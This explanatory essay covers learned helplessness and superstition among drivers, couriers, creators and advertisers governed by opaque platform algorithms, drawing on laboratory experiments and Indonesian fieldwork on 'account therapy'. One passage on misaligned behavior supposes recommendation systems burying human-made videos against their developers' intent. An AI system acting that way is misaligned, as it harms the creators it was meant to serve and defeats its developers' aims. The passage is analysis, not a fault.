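# Learned helplessness and superstition among people governed by opaque algorithms

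## Who is governed by opaque algorithms, and four ways people respond

Companies that sell rides, deliveries, entertainment and online advertising use software to decide who gets work, attention or customers. Three groups gain or lose money from those decisions: gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, who take one job at a time through an app; creators, who publish videos or posts and earn money from their audience; and advertisers, many of them small shops, who pay a platform to show their ads to likely buyers. Few of them can find out how the software decides. An *opaque algorithm* is an automated decision system whose rules the people subject to it cannot see, because the rules are secret, complex or constantly changing.

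Psychologists studied a similar predicament long before platforms existed. They exposed people and animals to outcomes that did not depend on what they did, and described two habits that can follow. Some subjects gave up and stayed passive even after the experimenters restored their control, which is called *learned helplessness*. Others kept repeating a useless act as if it caused the outcome, which is called *superstition*. Applying either term to the driver who no longer complains or the creator who will only post at four minutes past six requires a test first, because some of these people have correctly worked out what the system does and others have good reasons for giving up.

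### Three decisions

In the spring of 2022, Guerrero, who delivered for Uber Eats on foot, began getting far fewer orders. He told Fortune (2022) that he usually made $500 to $600 a week for 60 to 75 deliveries, but had just made $320 to $370 while working nearly twice the hours. His hourly pay had fallen by about two thirds. Guerrero blamed a change in the algorithm, though he admitted he had no proof. He thought the app favored drivers and gave walkers only the orders that drivers and cyclists had refused. A spokesperson denied that Uber Eats was phasing out walkers but confirmed that it had recently begun routing orders based on who could deliver fastest. Guerrero was therefore right that something had changed, and a rule that favors speed could well hurt people on foot, but the rest of his theory is unconfirmed.

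Creators face the same puzzle when their views fall. In June 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views in a campaign against "AI slop", low-grade video mass-produced with AI. Creators who make their own videos but never show their faces said that the campaign was penalizing them too. In October, YouTube changed its recommendations for short videos to favor creator-made work and disfavor accounts that collect other people's clips, according to *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026). A faceless creator whose audience shrank that autumn could suspect either measure, a dull run of videos, or a *shadowban* (a reduction in the visibility of someone's posts without telling them), because all of these look alike on the creator's screen.

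The advertiser might be a shop that sells candles. For two months, every €100 it spends on advertisements brings in €300 of sales. In the third month, with the same picture, text and budget, every €100 brings in only €60. The platform's software chooses who sees the advertisement, and the owner sees little more than the shop's spending and sales. Perhaps the likely buyers have all bought their candles, or a rival has started to outbid the shop, or the software has changed its prediction of who likes candles. The owner can swap the picture, raise the budget, or pause and restart the campaign, but has no obvious way to choose among these.

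### Secrecy, complexity and constant change

Some of this ignorance exists because companies withhold information. Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week, at less than €6 an hour. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* (2026), he recalls that drivers who refused too many rides got fewer offers, and that the high prices that drew drivers to an area had vanished by the time they arrived. He asked Uber for the data it held about him, and says the company refused or sent only part of it. Twelve organizations have asked delivery platforms to keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers and to give the main reasons for each decision, in an open letter set out in Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) describes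 a lawsuit claiming that Uber's pay-setting system breaches privacy law and has pushed down earnings. Uber rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

Publishing the rules would not help much where they are too complex to follow. *Freedom under algorithms* (2025), an article on management by software, notes that someone who doubts the result of ordinary tax software can retrace its steps, because programmers wrote them as explicit rules. A system that learned its behavior from data cannot be checked this way. The article also argues, without measuring it, that the more robust and useful such systems become in a changing world, the less predictable their outputs will be. Workers would then be in the position of a diner the article imagines, who orders healthy food but is always served something unrelated to her order, so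 she cannot use her choices to eat healthily.

Constant change is the most underrated of the three obstacles, because it makes knowledge that was once correct out of date. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz point out in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017) that social media feeds often change more frequently than older technologies did. Sometimes the metrics change too. In August 2026 YouTube said that it would soon count a view for every format from the moment a video starts playing, as it already did for short videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is changing how it counts views*). A creator who compares the months before and after such a switch may see "views" change even though the audience hasn't.

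People who pay rent with what they earn on a platform mostly can't switch to another as easily as a casual social media user can, and there is some evidence that stakes affect judgment too. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which 40 students clicked for points that arrived regardless of the clicking. Students who could exchange the points for photocopy vouchers clicked more, and felt more in control, than students who got only points. The stakes were much smaller than rent, so we can't infer much about drivers from the size of the effect. Dependence also makes it harder to learn whether a habit works, because a person has to drop the habit now and then to see what happens, and people who are short of money will be reluctant to risk an evening's earnings.

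### Contingency

What such a person would like to know has a simple measure. The *contingency* between an action and an outcome is how much the action changes the chance of the outcome:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Contingency runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the action makes the outcome more likely, and zero means the action makes no difference. Ben Ali's complaint that refusing rides lowered the chance of further offers is a claim of negative contingency.

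Suppose a driver recorded 30 slow evenings. On 20 of them, the driver closed and reopened the app, hoping this would bring an order.

| | Order followed | No order | Evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted the app | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Left it alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An order followed on 12 of the 20 evenings with a restart and on 6 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 0.6, so the contingency is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the driver remembers the 12 successes. Because the driver restarted on two thirds of the evenings, two thirds of the orders would be expected to follow a restart even if it had no effect, though 12 out of 18 sounds like good evidence. To see that the restart does nothing, the driver has to give full weight to the bottom row, the evenings when the driver did nothing memorable.

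Real records are harder to learn from than this one. With so few evenings, luck alone would typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 0.19 in either direction, so a restart that truly raised the chance of an order by 0.2 could easily have produced the same table. The driver also probably doesn't restart at random. Restarting only on the slowest evenings can make a useful restart look useless. If the driver restarts only after a long wait, when demand is about to pick up, the restart can seem to bring orders that would have come anyway. Tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to restart would remove this bias, but there would still be too few evenings.

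The contingency of an act can also vary with the circumstances. Stuart, a delivery company, advises couriers to restart the app when its system cannot detect their phone's connection. Suppose the connection drops on one evening in ten, and a restart then raises the chance of an order from zero to 0.6 but does nothing on the other nine evenings. Averaged over all evenings, the contingency is 0.06, which no courier could detect from a month's notes, even though restarting is the best thing to do when the connection has dropped. Yandex's help page for drivers, *I'm not getting any new orders*, likewise advises them to check their connection, and also to look for restrictions on their account and to move around instead of parking.

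Sometimes drivers lose work for reasons that have nothing to do with their conduct. In 2024, Uber began locking New York drivers out of its app when demand was low. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) attributes the lockouts to a city rule requiring companies to pay drivers for idle time between rides, and reports that some drivers estimate they lost as much as 50% of their wages. Etykala Reddy, a 62-year-old driver in Queens, complained to Khafagy (2024) in *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*, "It doesn’t tell me how long I’m going to be locked out". A spotless record might not have helped Reddy, since Uber was trying to save on pay for idle time, not punish drivers.

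One person's notes will rarely settle such questions. An *audit* has a better chance because it systematically measures what an algorithm does, from outside or from the system's own data, and can combine records from thousands of evenings.

### Four responses

Learned helplessness, strictly defined, means no longer trying to influence outcomes after a period without control, even where trying would now work. To diagnose it, an observer has to show that control exists, that the person has had a fair chance to discover this, and that the person still doesn't try. The second condition matters because a courier who has never heard that the company now reads appeals is uninformed, not helpless, and one message may be enough to fix that.

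*Resignation* looks like helplessness from outside, but it means giving up because one judges that acting isn't worth the effort. That judgment can be right even when acting has some effect. If an appeal takes an hour and has a one in twenty chance of recovering €40, it is worth €2 on average, and a driver who can earn more than that in an hour should let it go. Resignation can be told apart from helplessness by making appeals worthwhile and telling people about the change, because only resigned people will start appealing again.

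Superstition is acting as if one's behavior produces an outcome when the contingency is zero. An observer needs to show that the contingency is zero, or too near zero to matter, and that the person believes otherwise. Benvenuti and colleagues distinguish the act from the belief, which psychologists call the *illusion of control* and usually measure by asking people how much control they think they have. The two tend to go together, but not always. A driver who turns down paid work to protect a ritual shows much stronger belief than one who restarts the app because it takes five seconds and might help.

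The last response is *informed adaptation*, in which a person acts on a true belief about the system. An example is someone who drives downtown at rush hour because they correctly believe that the orders are there. Correct resignation also rests on a true belief, and differs only in that the person has found nothing worth doing.

A driver who logs off at nine on a slow Tuesday may have learned from a bad winter that nothing helps, even though moving two streets over would bring her an order. She may have worked out that another hour would earn less than the fuel costs. She may believe, wrongly, that logging off early "resets" her standing and brings better jobs on Wednesday. Or she may know that demand in her district collapses at nine and picks up at eleven, and plan to come back then. Her logging off would look the same in all four cases. Measuring the contingency between her actions and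 the jobs she gets can rule out some explanations. If moving two streets over would do nothing, she isn't helpless, and if logging off early did bring better jobs, she isn't superstitious. Researchers would still need to ask her why she logged off.

### Folk theories

What she thinks is usually called a *folk theory*, an informal account, right or wrong, that people use to explain how a system works. Social media researchers took the term from cognitive science, where Gelman and Legare had used it for the intuitive causal theories by which people explain the world and intervene in it. The term suited users' ideas about the feed, the stream of posts that a platform selects for each user. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues noted in 2015 that many users did not know that software was selecting the posts, and those who did had to guess how. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* collected ten folk theories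 from interviews with 40 Facebook users. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors from 3,375 people in the first of three studies of Facebook and Twitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz examined 102,827 tweets from a protest against a false report that Twitter was about to let an algorithm reorder its timeline. Most of the theories they found included no mechanism and described the algorithm only as an outside force that would ruin things, so they broadened the definition of a folk theory to include opinions about a system's consequences.

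People seem to hold such theories more because they are useful than because they are true. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), an interview study with 28 participants, treats a theory as good enough if it helps the user reach a goal. That reasonably describes what people want from a theory, but it is flawed as a standard, because the driver with the 12 remembered successes would also call the restart theory useful. Interviews alone can't show whether someone who finds a folk theory useful is an informed adapter or a superstitious one.

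### Misaligned behavior

*Misaligned behavior* is conduct by an AI system that goes against what its users or developers intend. The New York lockouts hurt drivers but don't qualify, because the software was doing what Uber wanted. The faceless creators' complaint comes closer. If YouTube set out to remove machine-made filler and its systems also bury work made by people, those systems are doing something their developers did not intend, and the creators are well placed to notice it first. But their evidence is a drop in views, which can also happen in an ordinary bad month.

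To *contest* a decision or a system is to challenge it and seek to have it changed, alone or with others. The question is how well people who see only outcomes can notice when an AI system is acting against them or against its developers' intentions, and whether they then contest it. Superstition would make this harder to notice, since people who credit or blame their own rituals have less reason to suspect the system. Helplessness would make people less likely to contest it. With correct resignation, people might notice the problem but keep quiet because complaining gets them nowhere, in which case the complaints procedure needs repair.

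## Laboratory experiments on outcomes people cannot control

In a laboratory, an experimenter can make an outcome independent of what people do and watch how they behave. Nobody can do this with a driver's habits and the orders that follow. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s. For decades, those who studied helplessness and those who studied superstition got results that seem incompatible, although some of the conditions were nearly identical, including the pitch of the noise.

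### The yoked design

Helplessness research began with an accident. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 shocks, each with a tone, and then put them in a box where a jump over a low hurdle would end a shock. Other dogs learned this easily, but most of the shocked dogs never did. Seligman and Maier suspected that the dogs' lack of control had done the damage, and not the shocks themselves. In 1967 they published an experiment that separated the two:

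1. Dogs in the escapable group receive shocks and can end each one by pressing a panel.
2. Each dog in the inescapable group has a partner in the escapable group. Its shocks start when the partner's start and stop when the partner presses the panel, and nothing it does itself makes any difference. Psychologists call such an animal "yoked".
3. A third group receives no shocks.
4. All three groups then go into the hurdle box, where any dog can end a shock by jumping.

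Each dog that could escape the shocks was paired with one that could not, and both received physically identical shocks, so any later difference between them must have come from control. The inescapable group failed to learn to jump, while the escapable group learned as well as the dogs that had received no shocks. Without the escapable group, the experimenters could not have told whether the shocks or the lack of control caused the failure. Seligman and Maier also found that dogs that first experienced escapable shock still learned to jump after later inescapable shock, an effect they called immunization.

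In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed the research that followed. In their theory, a yoked dog learns that the shock is equally likely to end whether or not it acts, and expects the same in the next place. It then has less reason to try, and if it does jump, it is slow to connect the jump with the relief. To learn that its acts are useless, the dog must notice that shocks also end when it does nothing. This contradicted the view, held by many psychologists of the time, that animals learn only from what follows an act.

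### Hiroto's noise

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, tested for learned helplessness in 96 psychology students, using a 110-decibel tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone by pressing a red button. In another group the button did nothing, and each of the 30 tones lasted its full five seconds. Hiroto told both groups that they could do something to stop the tone. A third group skipped this stage. All three groups then moved to another table, which had a box with a sliding knob. In each trial, a warning light came on for five seconds, followed by the tone for another five. Sliding the knob to the correct side, which alternated from trial to trial, ended either one.

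Students who had pressed the useless button failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for students whose button had worked and 11% for students who had had no button. Hiroto also told half of the students that success with the knob depended on their skill, and the other half that he controlled the solution and they would be guessing. The knob worked the same way for both halves, but the students told they would be guessing were slower and avoided the tone on an average of only 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the others.

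Hiroto did not yoke the tones, so the useless-button group heard 150 seconds of noise and the working-button group only about 42. He replied that both groups rated the tone as equally unpleasant, but three and a half times as much noise could wear people down without changing how they rate it. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, fixed this problem by giving yoked students exactly the same tones as their partners. They also tested whether helplessness would carry over between different kinds of task. Some students heard inescapable noise and then solved anagrams. Others worked on insoluble puzzles, in which the experimenter called their choices right or wrong on a fixed schedule, and then heard noise they could stop. They found deficits in every combination of tasks, though not on every measure.

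Other experiments did not produce the expected helplessness. Roth and Bootzin (1974), in *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, gave random feedback to students working on concept-learning problems, who then tried harder than the comparison group to control an unpleasant event. Csifcsák, Melsæter and Mittner, in *Intermittent absence of control during reinforcement learning interferes with Pavlovian bias*, had 46 adults play a card game for points. In three of the nine blocks, the yoked players received gains and losses copied from a partner's game. They played no worse in the blocks where their own choices counted again.

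Csifcsák and his co-authors concluded that their manipulation was too weak to produce helplessness. But it included 240 rounds of meaningless feedback, far more than Hiroto's 30 tones. A better explanation may be that the players had control in a practice session, in a full block on an earlier day and between the random blocks, which could have immunized them as escapable shock immunized the dogs. Most people who work on platforms have a similar history. Their choices affected their results before a bad month, and still do in other parts of the job.

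### Passivity as the default

The original theory never explained why the dogs' passivity lasted only two or three days, which is odd if they had learned a lasting fact about the world. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the theory. They now hold that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged aversive events, and that an animal instead learns, when it can, that it has control.

Most of the evidence comes from rats that can stop shocks to the tail by turning a small wheel, and from yoked partners whose wheels do nothing. As Baratta and colleagues describe it, inescapable shock strongly activates neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These neurons release serotonin into brain areas that govern fear and escape. Yoked rats don't become passive if experimenters destroy or inhibit this structure, and rats that have never been shocked behave as if they had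 been when drugs activate its serotonin neurons. When the wheel works, circuits in the prefrontal cortex respond to the rat's control and dampen the reaction in the brainstem. The experience of control also changes how these circuits respond to later shocks, which would explain immunization.

The old theory implies that helping people who have given up means getting them to unlearn a belief, while the revised theory implies that they need to experience control. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) reports a human experiment that fits the revised theory. Participants made less and less effort to avoid an unpleasant tone they could not control, then recovered when a new setting gave them control. Those who recovered most also showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. A new setting might also revive participants who were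 just bored, so the brain data are more interesting than the recovery itself.

The theory applies less clearly to a courier who stops getting orders. Maier and Seligman once predicted that food delivered regardless of an animal's behavior would produce the same deficit as shock. The revised theory starts from the brain's reaction to prolonged aversive events, so it gives less reason to expect this. A bad month on a delivery app may be aversive enough to trigger passivity, but these experiments can't show that it is.

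### Skinner's pigeons

Superstition researchers had studied food that arrives regardless of behavior. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) kept pigeons at 75% of their normal weight and used a clock to swing a food hopper into the cage for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

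Skinner thought that a bird repeats whatever it happens to be doing when food appears. This makes the next delivery more likely to follow the same act, which strengthens the habit. Food every 15 seconds established habits very well and food every minute much less so, because during a longer wait the bird does many other things and the habit goes unrewarded more often. Once a habit existed, less frequent food could sustain it. When Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes for one bird, it kept performing its habit at a high rate. Another bird hopped from side to side, and after he turned off the food, it made more than 10,000 hops before it more or less stopped.

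These observations became famous, but Skinner's explanation has not held up well. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment*, points out that Skinner left out basic details, such as the number of sessions and how he identified the responses. Steele also describes a 1971 study in which Staddon and Simmelhag recorded everything that six pigeons did between food deliveries. For its first seven sessions, one bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper opening. By Skinner's reasoning, this should have become its permanent habit, but the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall around the hopper and did so for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made similar switches.

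Timberlake and Lucas later found that pigeons fed regardless of what they do behave too much alike for accident to explain it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, report that nearly all of those birds turned away from the hopper after eating, circled, and came back before the next delivery, much as pigeons search a field for grain. Chickens on the same kind of schedule scratched and pecked at the floor, as chickens normally do. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, objected that such studies focus on settled behavior and so do not really repeat Skinner's experiment. Accident may shape behavior in the first few minutes, but many of Skinner's "superstitions" were probably what hungry pigeons do when food is coming.

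People make a cleaner test of superstition than animals do because they don't forage for points on a counter. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put each of 20 students in a booth with three levers and a counter that gained a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average. He did not ask them to do anything in particular. Only three developed lasting superstitions. One of them made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, and another touched things around the booth.

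### The failure light

Matute (1994), in *Learned Helplessness and Superstitious Behavior as Opposite Effects of Uncontrollable Reinforcement*, contrasted the two traditions. Hiroto and Seligman's apparatus had a red light that flashed whenever a tone stopped by itself, so students knew they had failed to stop it. Matute ran a version of their experiment without the light. Toledo and Sério (2010) describe the experiment in *Desamparo aprendido e comportamento supersticioso*. It had 42 students in three groups and used 40 bursts of noise. Students in the escape group could stop the noise by typing 2 and then 1. The yoked students could type whatever they liked, but their noise stopped only when a partner's noise had stopped.

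Eleven of the 14 yoked students settled on a response and repeated it until the last trial. They then did as well as everyone else on anagrams. In a second experiment, Matute restored the light that signaled failure, and the deficit on the later task returned. It seems that the students without the light never noticed that they lacked control, because the noise stopped after they typed something and they concluded that their typing had stopped it.

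This is probably the most useful result in the literature for thinking about platforms. An opaque algorithm seldom signals failure as clearly as a red light does. When a creator's post does badly, the low number could mean that a ritual failed, or that it worked and the post would otherwise have done even worse.

Matute worried that the yoking had encouraged superstition. As the partners learned the code, their noises got shorter, so the yoked students heard shorter noises too, as if their own skill were improving. In *Human Reactions to Uncontrollable Outcomes* (1995), she therefore set the durations in advance. Each of the 40 noises lasted either one second, which could feel like a successful escape, or the full five. The short noises made up 75% for some groups and 25% for others, and were either scattered at random or grouped at the end.

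Superstition appeared mainly in the two groups that heard the short noises at the end, whether these made up 75% or 25% of the total. When short and long noises came in random order, some students repeated a response for several trials but soon went back to varying it. None of the four groups became helpless, even those that heard the full five seconds on 30 of 40 trials. When they later got real control, no group did significantly worse than untreated students.

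Matute's method of counting superstitions exaggerates the effect of order. She counted a response as a superstition if a student repeated it from any trial through to the last, with no minimum number of repetitions. A student whose response seemed to work at the start of a run of short noises had no reason to drop it before the session ended. In the random groups, a long noise would soon have given the same student a reason to drop it.

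Toledo and Sério ran their own test with 50 students and got less clear results. None of the 20 students without control met Matute's criterion for superstition, and only five met a looser one, which required the same sequence on at least four trials. In the second phase, when everyone could stop the noise, the two groups that had lacked control stopped an average of 7.4 and 8.2 of the 20 noises, compared with 12.9 for students who had skipped the first phase. With ten students in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. Four of the ten who had skipped the first phase also learned slowly or not at all, so slow learning alone is not enough to diagnose learned helplessness in a student.

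Individual records were more revealing than the averages. Thirteen students, including some who had real control, had fallen into a repetitive pattern in the first phase, and none of them looked helpless in the second. Everyone who had pressed the keys more than 200 times in the first phase stopped most of the noises in the second. Superstition may protect people from helplessness by keeping them active, as Matute suspected. But the students chose how often to press, and the more energetic ones may simply have pressed more in both phases.

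Instructions probably explain part of the gap between Ono's three students in 20 and Matute's 11 in 14. Ono's students had no task, whereas Matute's, like Hiroto's, were told to try to stop the noise, and people told to look for a solution will more easily believe in a false one.

### Why some people give up and others develop rituals

People might stop exploring because their actions have no effect, because the average reward for exploring is low, or because exploring is rarely rewarded. In *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, Teodorescu and Erev (2014) tested these explanations and found that the frequency of rewards predicted exploration better than either perceived control or the average reward. They reproduced the behavior with a simple model in which people base decisions on a few past experiences.

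Suppose that trying a new neighborhood takes 50 cents' worth of a courier's time and brings an extra €9 one time in ten, for an average net gain of 40 cents. A courier who judges by her last five attempts has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of remembering no gain, and will then stop trying new neighborhoods. If new neighborhoods instead brought an extra €1 nine times out of ten, the average would be the same, but five attempts would show a net loss less than 1% of the time. So a courier can give up on something that is worth doing, and that does depend on her choices, because it rarely brings a gain.

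Frequent rewards encourage rituals. In *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment*, participants looked for patterns of keypresses that would earn a reward, although the keys had no effect on the rewards. They followed a *win-stay, lose-shift* rule, repeating whatever they had done just before a reward and changing it after a failure. Those who received frequent rewards converged on a few patterns and felt more in control. Their sense of control tracked the reward rate they thought they had received, which sometimes differed from the actual rate.

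If someone follows this rule strictly and each attempt has a chance *p* of a reward, a new ritual lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, counting the failure that ends it. That is four attempts when rewards come 75% of the time and 1.3 when they come 25% of the time, so in the second case most rituals end after one attempt. The rule also explains why Matute's students kept their responses when the short noises came in an unbroken run.

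The more often people act, the more often the outcome they want will follow by coincidence. The table shows what would happen over 100 occasions when acting makes no difference.

| Chance of reward | Occasions with the act | Act, then reward | Act, then nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 |

When rewards are common, someone who acts on 80 of 100 occasions may see 60 apparent successes, with only 20 occasions of not acting for comparison. Someone who acts just as often when rewards are rare may see 60 failures.

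Psychologists used to attribute the illusion of control to vanity because people feel it more strongly about their own acts than about events they merely watch. The 2015 review *Illusions of causality* notes that the classic experiments did not report how often the involved participants acted, so their stronger illusions may have come from acting more often. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo tested the two explanations by yoking observers to actors, so that both saw the same sequence of acts and outcomes. Participants who acted more often developed stronger illusions, and so did the observers yoked to them, which vanity can't explain.

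In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants often claimed to control events that they did not influence, mainly when their actions and the events happened to be correlated. Simulations showed that sensitivity to such chance correlations was enough to produce the illusion. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe asked people after each event whether they had caused it, and about 80% of the answers were right. This suggests that people detect contingency fairly well, and go wrong largely because small samples contain accidental patterns.

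Early luck can lead people to persist after rewards decline. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* describes experiments in which participants tried to light a bulb. Participants felt more in control when the bulb lit more often, and those who felt more in control kept going for longer when rewards later declined. A creator who did well in her first year may therefore keep up her rituals through a bad second year that would make a newcomer quit.

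Another theory holds that losing control makes people see patterns that aren't there. In experiments described in UT Austin's *Loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition ritual* (2008), Whitson and Galinsky asked half of their participants to recall a situation in which they had lacked control, such as an illness in the family, and the other half to recall one in which they had been in control. They then tested everyone with stories about superstitious rituals and with pictures, some of which were only scattered dots. Whitson concluded that a lack of control creates a "visceral need for order". The finding has not replicated well. Van Elk and Lodder reported in 2018 that experiments of this kind did not make people see more illusory patterns. Chance coincidences are enough to produce drivers' and creators' rituals without such a need.

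### From noise to platforms

The experiments suggest that frequent but irregular rewards should lead to rituals, and that rare rewards should lead to withdrawal. The evidence is stronger for the effect of frequency than for that of irregularity. Irregularity should matter because someone who gets an order exactly every ten minutes will soon learn to watch the clock, while someone who gets orders at odd times can always credit something they did recently. But irregular failures also break rituals, as they did in Matute's random groups. On a busy platform, we should expect many short-lived rituals rather than one that everybody keeps for years. Couriers in a dense city center should have more rituals than couriers in a quiet suburb, who should be more likely to have stopped trying.

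Superstitions about penalties should be strongest when the penalties are rare, because not being punished is the reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some participants tried to keep the word "bad" off a screen, though nothing they did affected it. Those who rarely or never saw the word were the most confident that they had found a method. Account suspensions are rare for most people, so almost any precaution against them will appear to work. Matute's failure light also suggests that clear notices of failure, such as a rejected appeal, should discourage people more than silence does.

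Some of the withdrawal would not be helplessness. The experimenter sets up the second phase of a noise experiment so that trying always works, but a courier in a quiet suburb may be right to go home, because waiting longer might not bring any orders.

Laboratory sessions are short. Toledo and Sério's first phase took about ten minutes, and superstitions may not last much longer than that in people who are alone with a task. Benvenuti and colleagues gave ten people three sessions of about six minutes each, in which points arrived regardless of their clicking. The median estimate of control fell from 5 out of 10 after the first session to 0 after the second. Workers have years to find out that a ritual is useless, but platforms keep changing, so they may never work under the same rules for long enough to find out.

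The experiments also isolated people who in real life would share what they had noticed. In another part of the same study, each participant watched the previous person do the task before taking over. The first person in each chain was an accomplice of the experimenters who clicked only while points were arriving. In the chains where the color signaling points stayed the same, nearly everyone copied this useless habit, and they felt more in control than the people who had worked alone. Similarly, a driver who would have dropped a ritual within a week may keep it because colleagues insist it works.

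The stakes were also small. Hiroto paid his students $2. The photocopy-voucher experiment by Benvenuti and colleagues suggests that larger stakes would strengthen rituals. People might also give up less often if they had more to lose, but these experiments did not test that.

The hardest difference to correct for is that the experimenters ensured that nothing the students did affected the noise. A sequence that a student kept typing was therefore certainly useless, but a courier's odd habit, such as restarting the app, may occasionally work. Unlike couriers, the students also lost nothing by experimenting, since the noise would have come whatever they pressed.

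## Fieldwork with drivers, couriers and freelancers

Fieldworkers interview platform workers, ride with them, read their chat groups and sometimes take the same jobs. Unlike Hiroto and Matute, they seldom know for certain that a habit is useless, but they can study habits that have developed over months, among colleagues, with a family's income at stake.

### Cold accounts in Yogyakarta

Motorcycle taxi drivers in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, pay specialists to treat accounts that have stopped getting orders. For *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’*, Mustika and Savirani studied drivers for Gojek, an app for rides, food delivery and courier services. They interviewed drivers, held group discussions and talked with drivers while riding as passengers. Mustika also joined a drivers' Telegram group with more than 28,000 members.

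The drivers distinguished three kinds of account. A *gacor* account, from an Indonesian phrase for finding orders easily, gets one order soon after another. An *anyep* ("cold") account gets fewer, and a *gagu* ("mute") account rarely gets any. An account can move from one kind to another. Gojek had cut the rate per kilometer, so drivers relied more and more on bonuses, which they earned by collecting points: one for a ride, two for a food delivery and three for a courier job. A driver whose account went cold lost fares and was likely to miss the bonus.

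Drivers disagreed about why an account goes cold. Some said its owner had been too picky about orders. Others blamed old phones with little memory, the growing number of drivers, the algorithm, or a deliberate decision by the company. One woman's account had always been gacor (busy with orders) but went cold after the pandemic began, and she guessed that Gojek was favoring men. One man couldn't explain why his account was gacor at one time and cold at another, since he had good ratings throughout and never refused an order.

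Several of these explanations could be true at once. The one about pickiness has some support in Gojek's rules, which once suspended drivers for half an hour if they refused two orders within an hour. But the man who never refused an order shows that accepting everything isn't enough. The growing number of drivers would explain a lot by itself, because the average driver would get fewer orders even if the software treated everyone alike. The woman's orders fell when other drivers were also getting fewer. To find out whether Gojek was favoring men, she would have had to compare her orders with those of men working the same hours in the same streets.

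### Account therapy

The specialists call their service *terapi akun*, or account therapy. A therapist usually takes over the owner's phone for a week, works the account to pick up orders, and frees up the phone's memory. The therapist and the owner share the week's earnings, and the owner also pays a fee. One therapist, ZR, charged 250,000 rupiah, about $18. His own account had stopped getting orders and Gojek had suspended it, although he had done nothing wrong. He studied the possible causes, and word spread that he could solve such problems.

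Some drivers gave accounts therapy in order to resell them at a higher price. One bought a quiet account for 1.6 million rupiah ($115) and resold it after therapy for 3 million ($215). Another driver, BA, said that selling one account for 2.5 million rupiah earned him as much as 28 days of driving, if he met the daily points target every day. At that rate, the first driver's markup of 1.4 million rupiah equals about 16 days of driving.

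Accepting every order, however far away, could plausibly revive an account. Mustika and Savirani report that Gojek's algorithm relies partly on drivers' history of accepting and rejecting orders. Cameron and Rahman report in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* that the ride-hailing companies they studied elsewhere also matched drivers with passengers partly by acceptance and cancellation rates.

Freeing memory could help for a different reason. If a slow phone displays an offer late, the driver may lose it regardless of the account's history. Technical problems are fairly common. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025), a review of research on platform work, cites a finding that three out of five American platform workers had lost earnings because of problems with an app.

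Owners could do both of these things themselves. The fee pays someone else to make a week of long, badly paid trips, and perhaps for some skill in choosing where to wait. Nobody has tested whether a specialist achieves more than a patient owner would, whether a week is the right length, or whether the account stays gacor after it returns to an owner who turns down long trips.

Therapists also benefit from timing, because owners come to them when orders are at their worst. Suppose every account has a cold week one time in four by chance, whatever happened the week before. If owners send in their accounts after a cold week, 75% will do better the following week even if the therapist does nothing useful. Cold spells may last longer. If 60% of cold weeks lead to another cold week, a useless treatment would still seem to cure 40% of accounts after one week, and 64% would have had at least one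 better week after two. One driver said, "You just need to be patient", and waiting might explain the improvement.

The resale profits don't settle the matter, because a reseller can buy several cold accounts and sell the ones that recover. They do show that buyers believe an account's good condition will last, although buyers can check only whether orders are coming in today.

Drivers could test the treatment themselves by collecting 60 cold accounts, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to treat it now or a week later, and counting the orders each group receives in the first week. To find out whether the therapist matters, they could ask some owners to accept every order and clear their phones on their own.

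Even if the therapy works, it can't help every driver. It doesn't bring more passengers into the city, so a driver whose account revives mostly gets orders that would have gone to other drivers. If every driver accepted every order, none of them would stand out.

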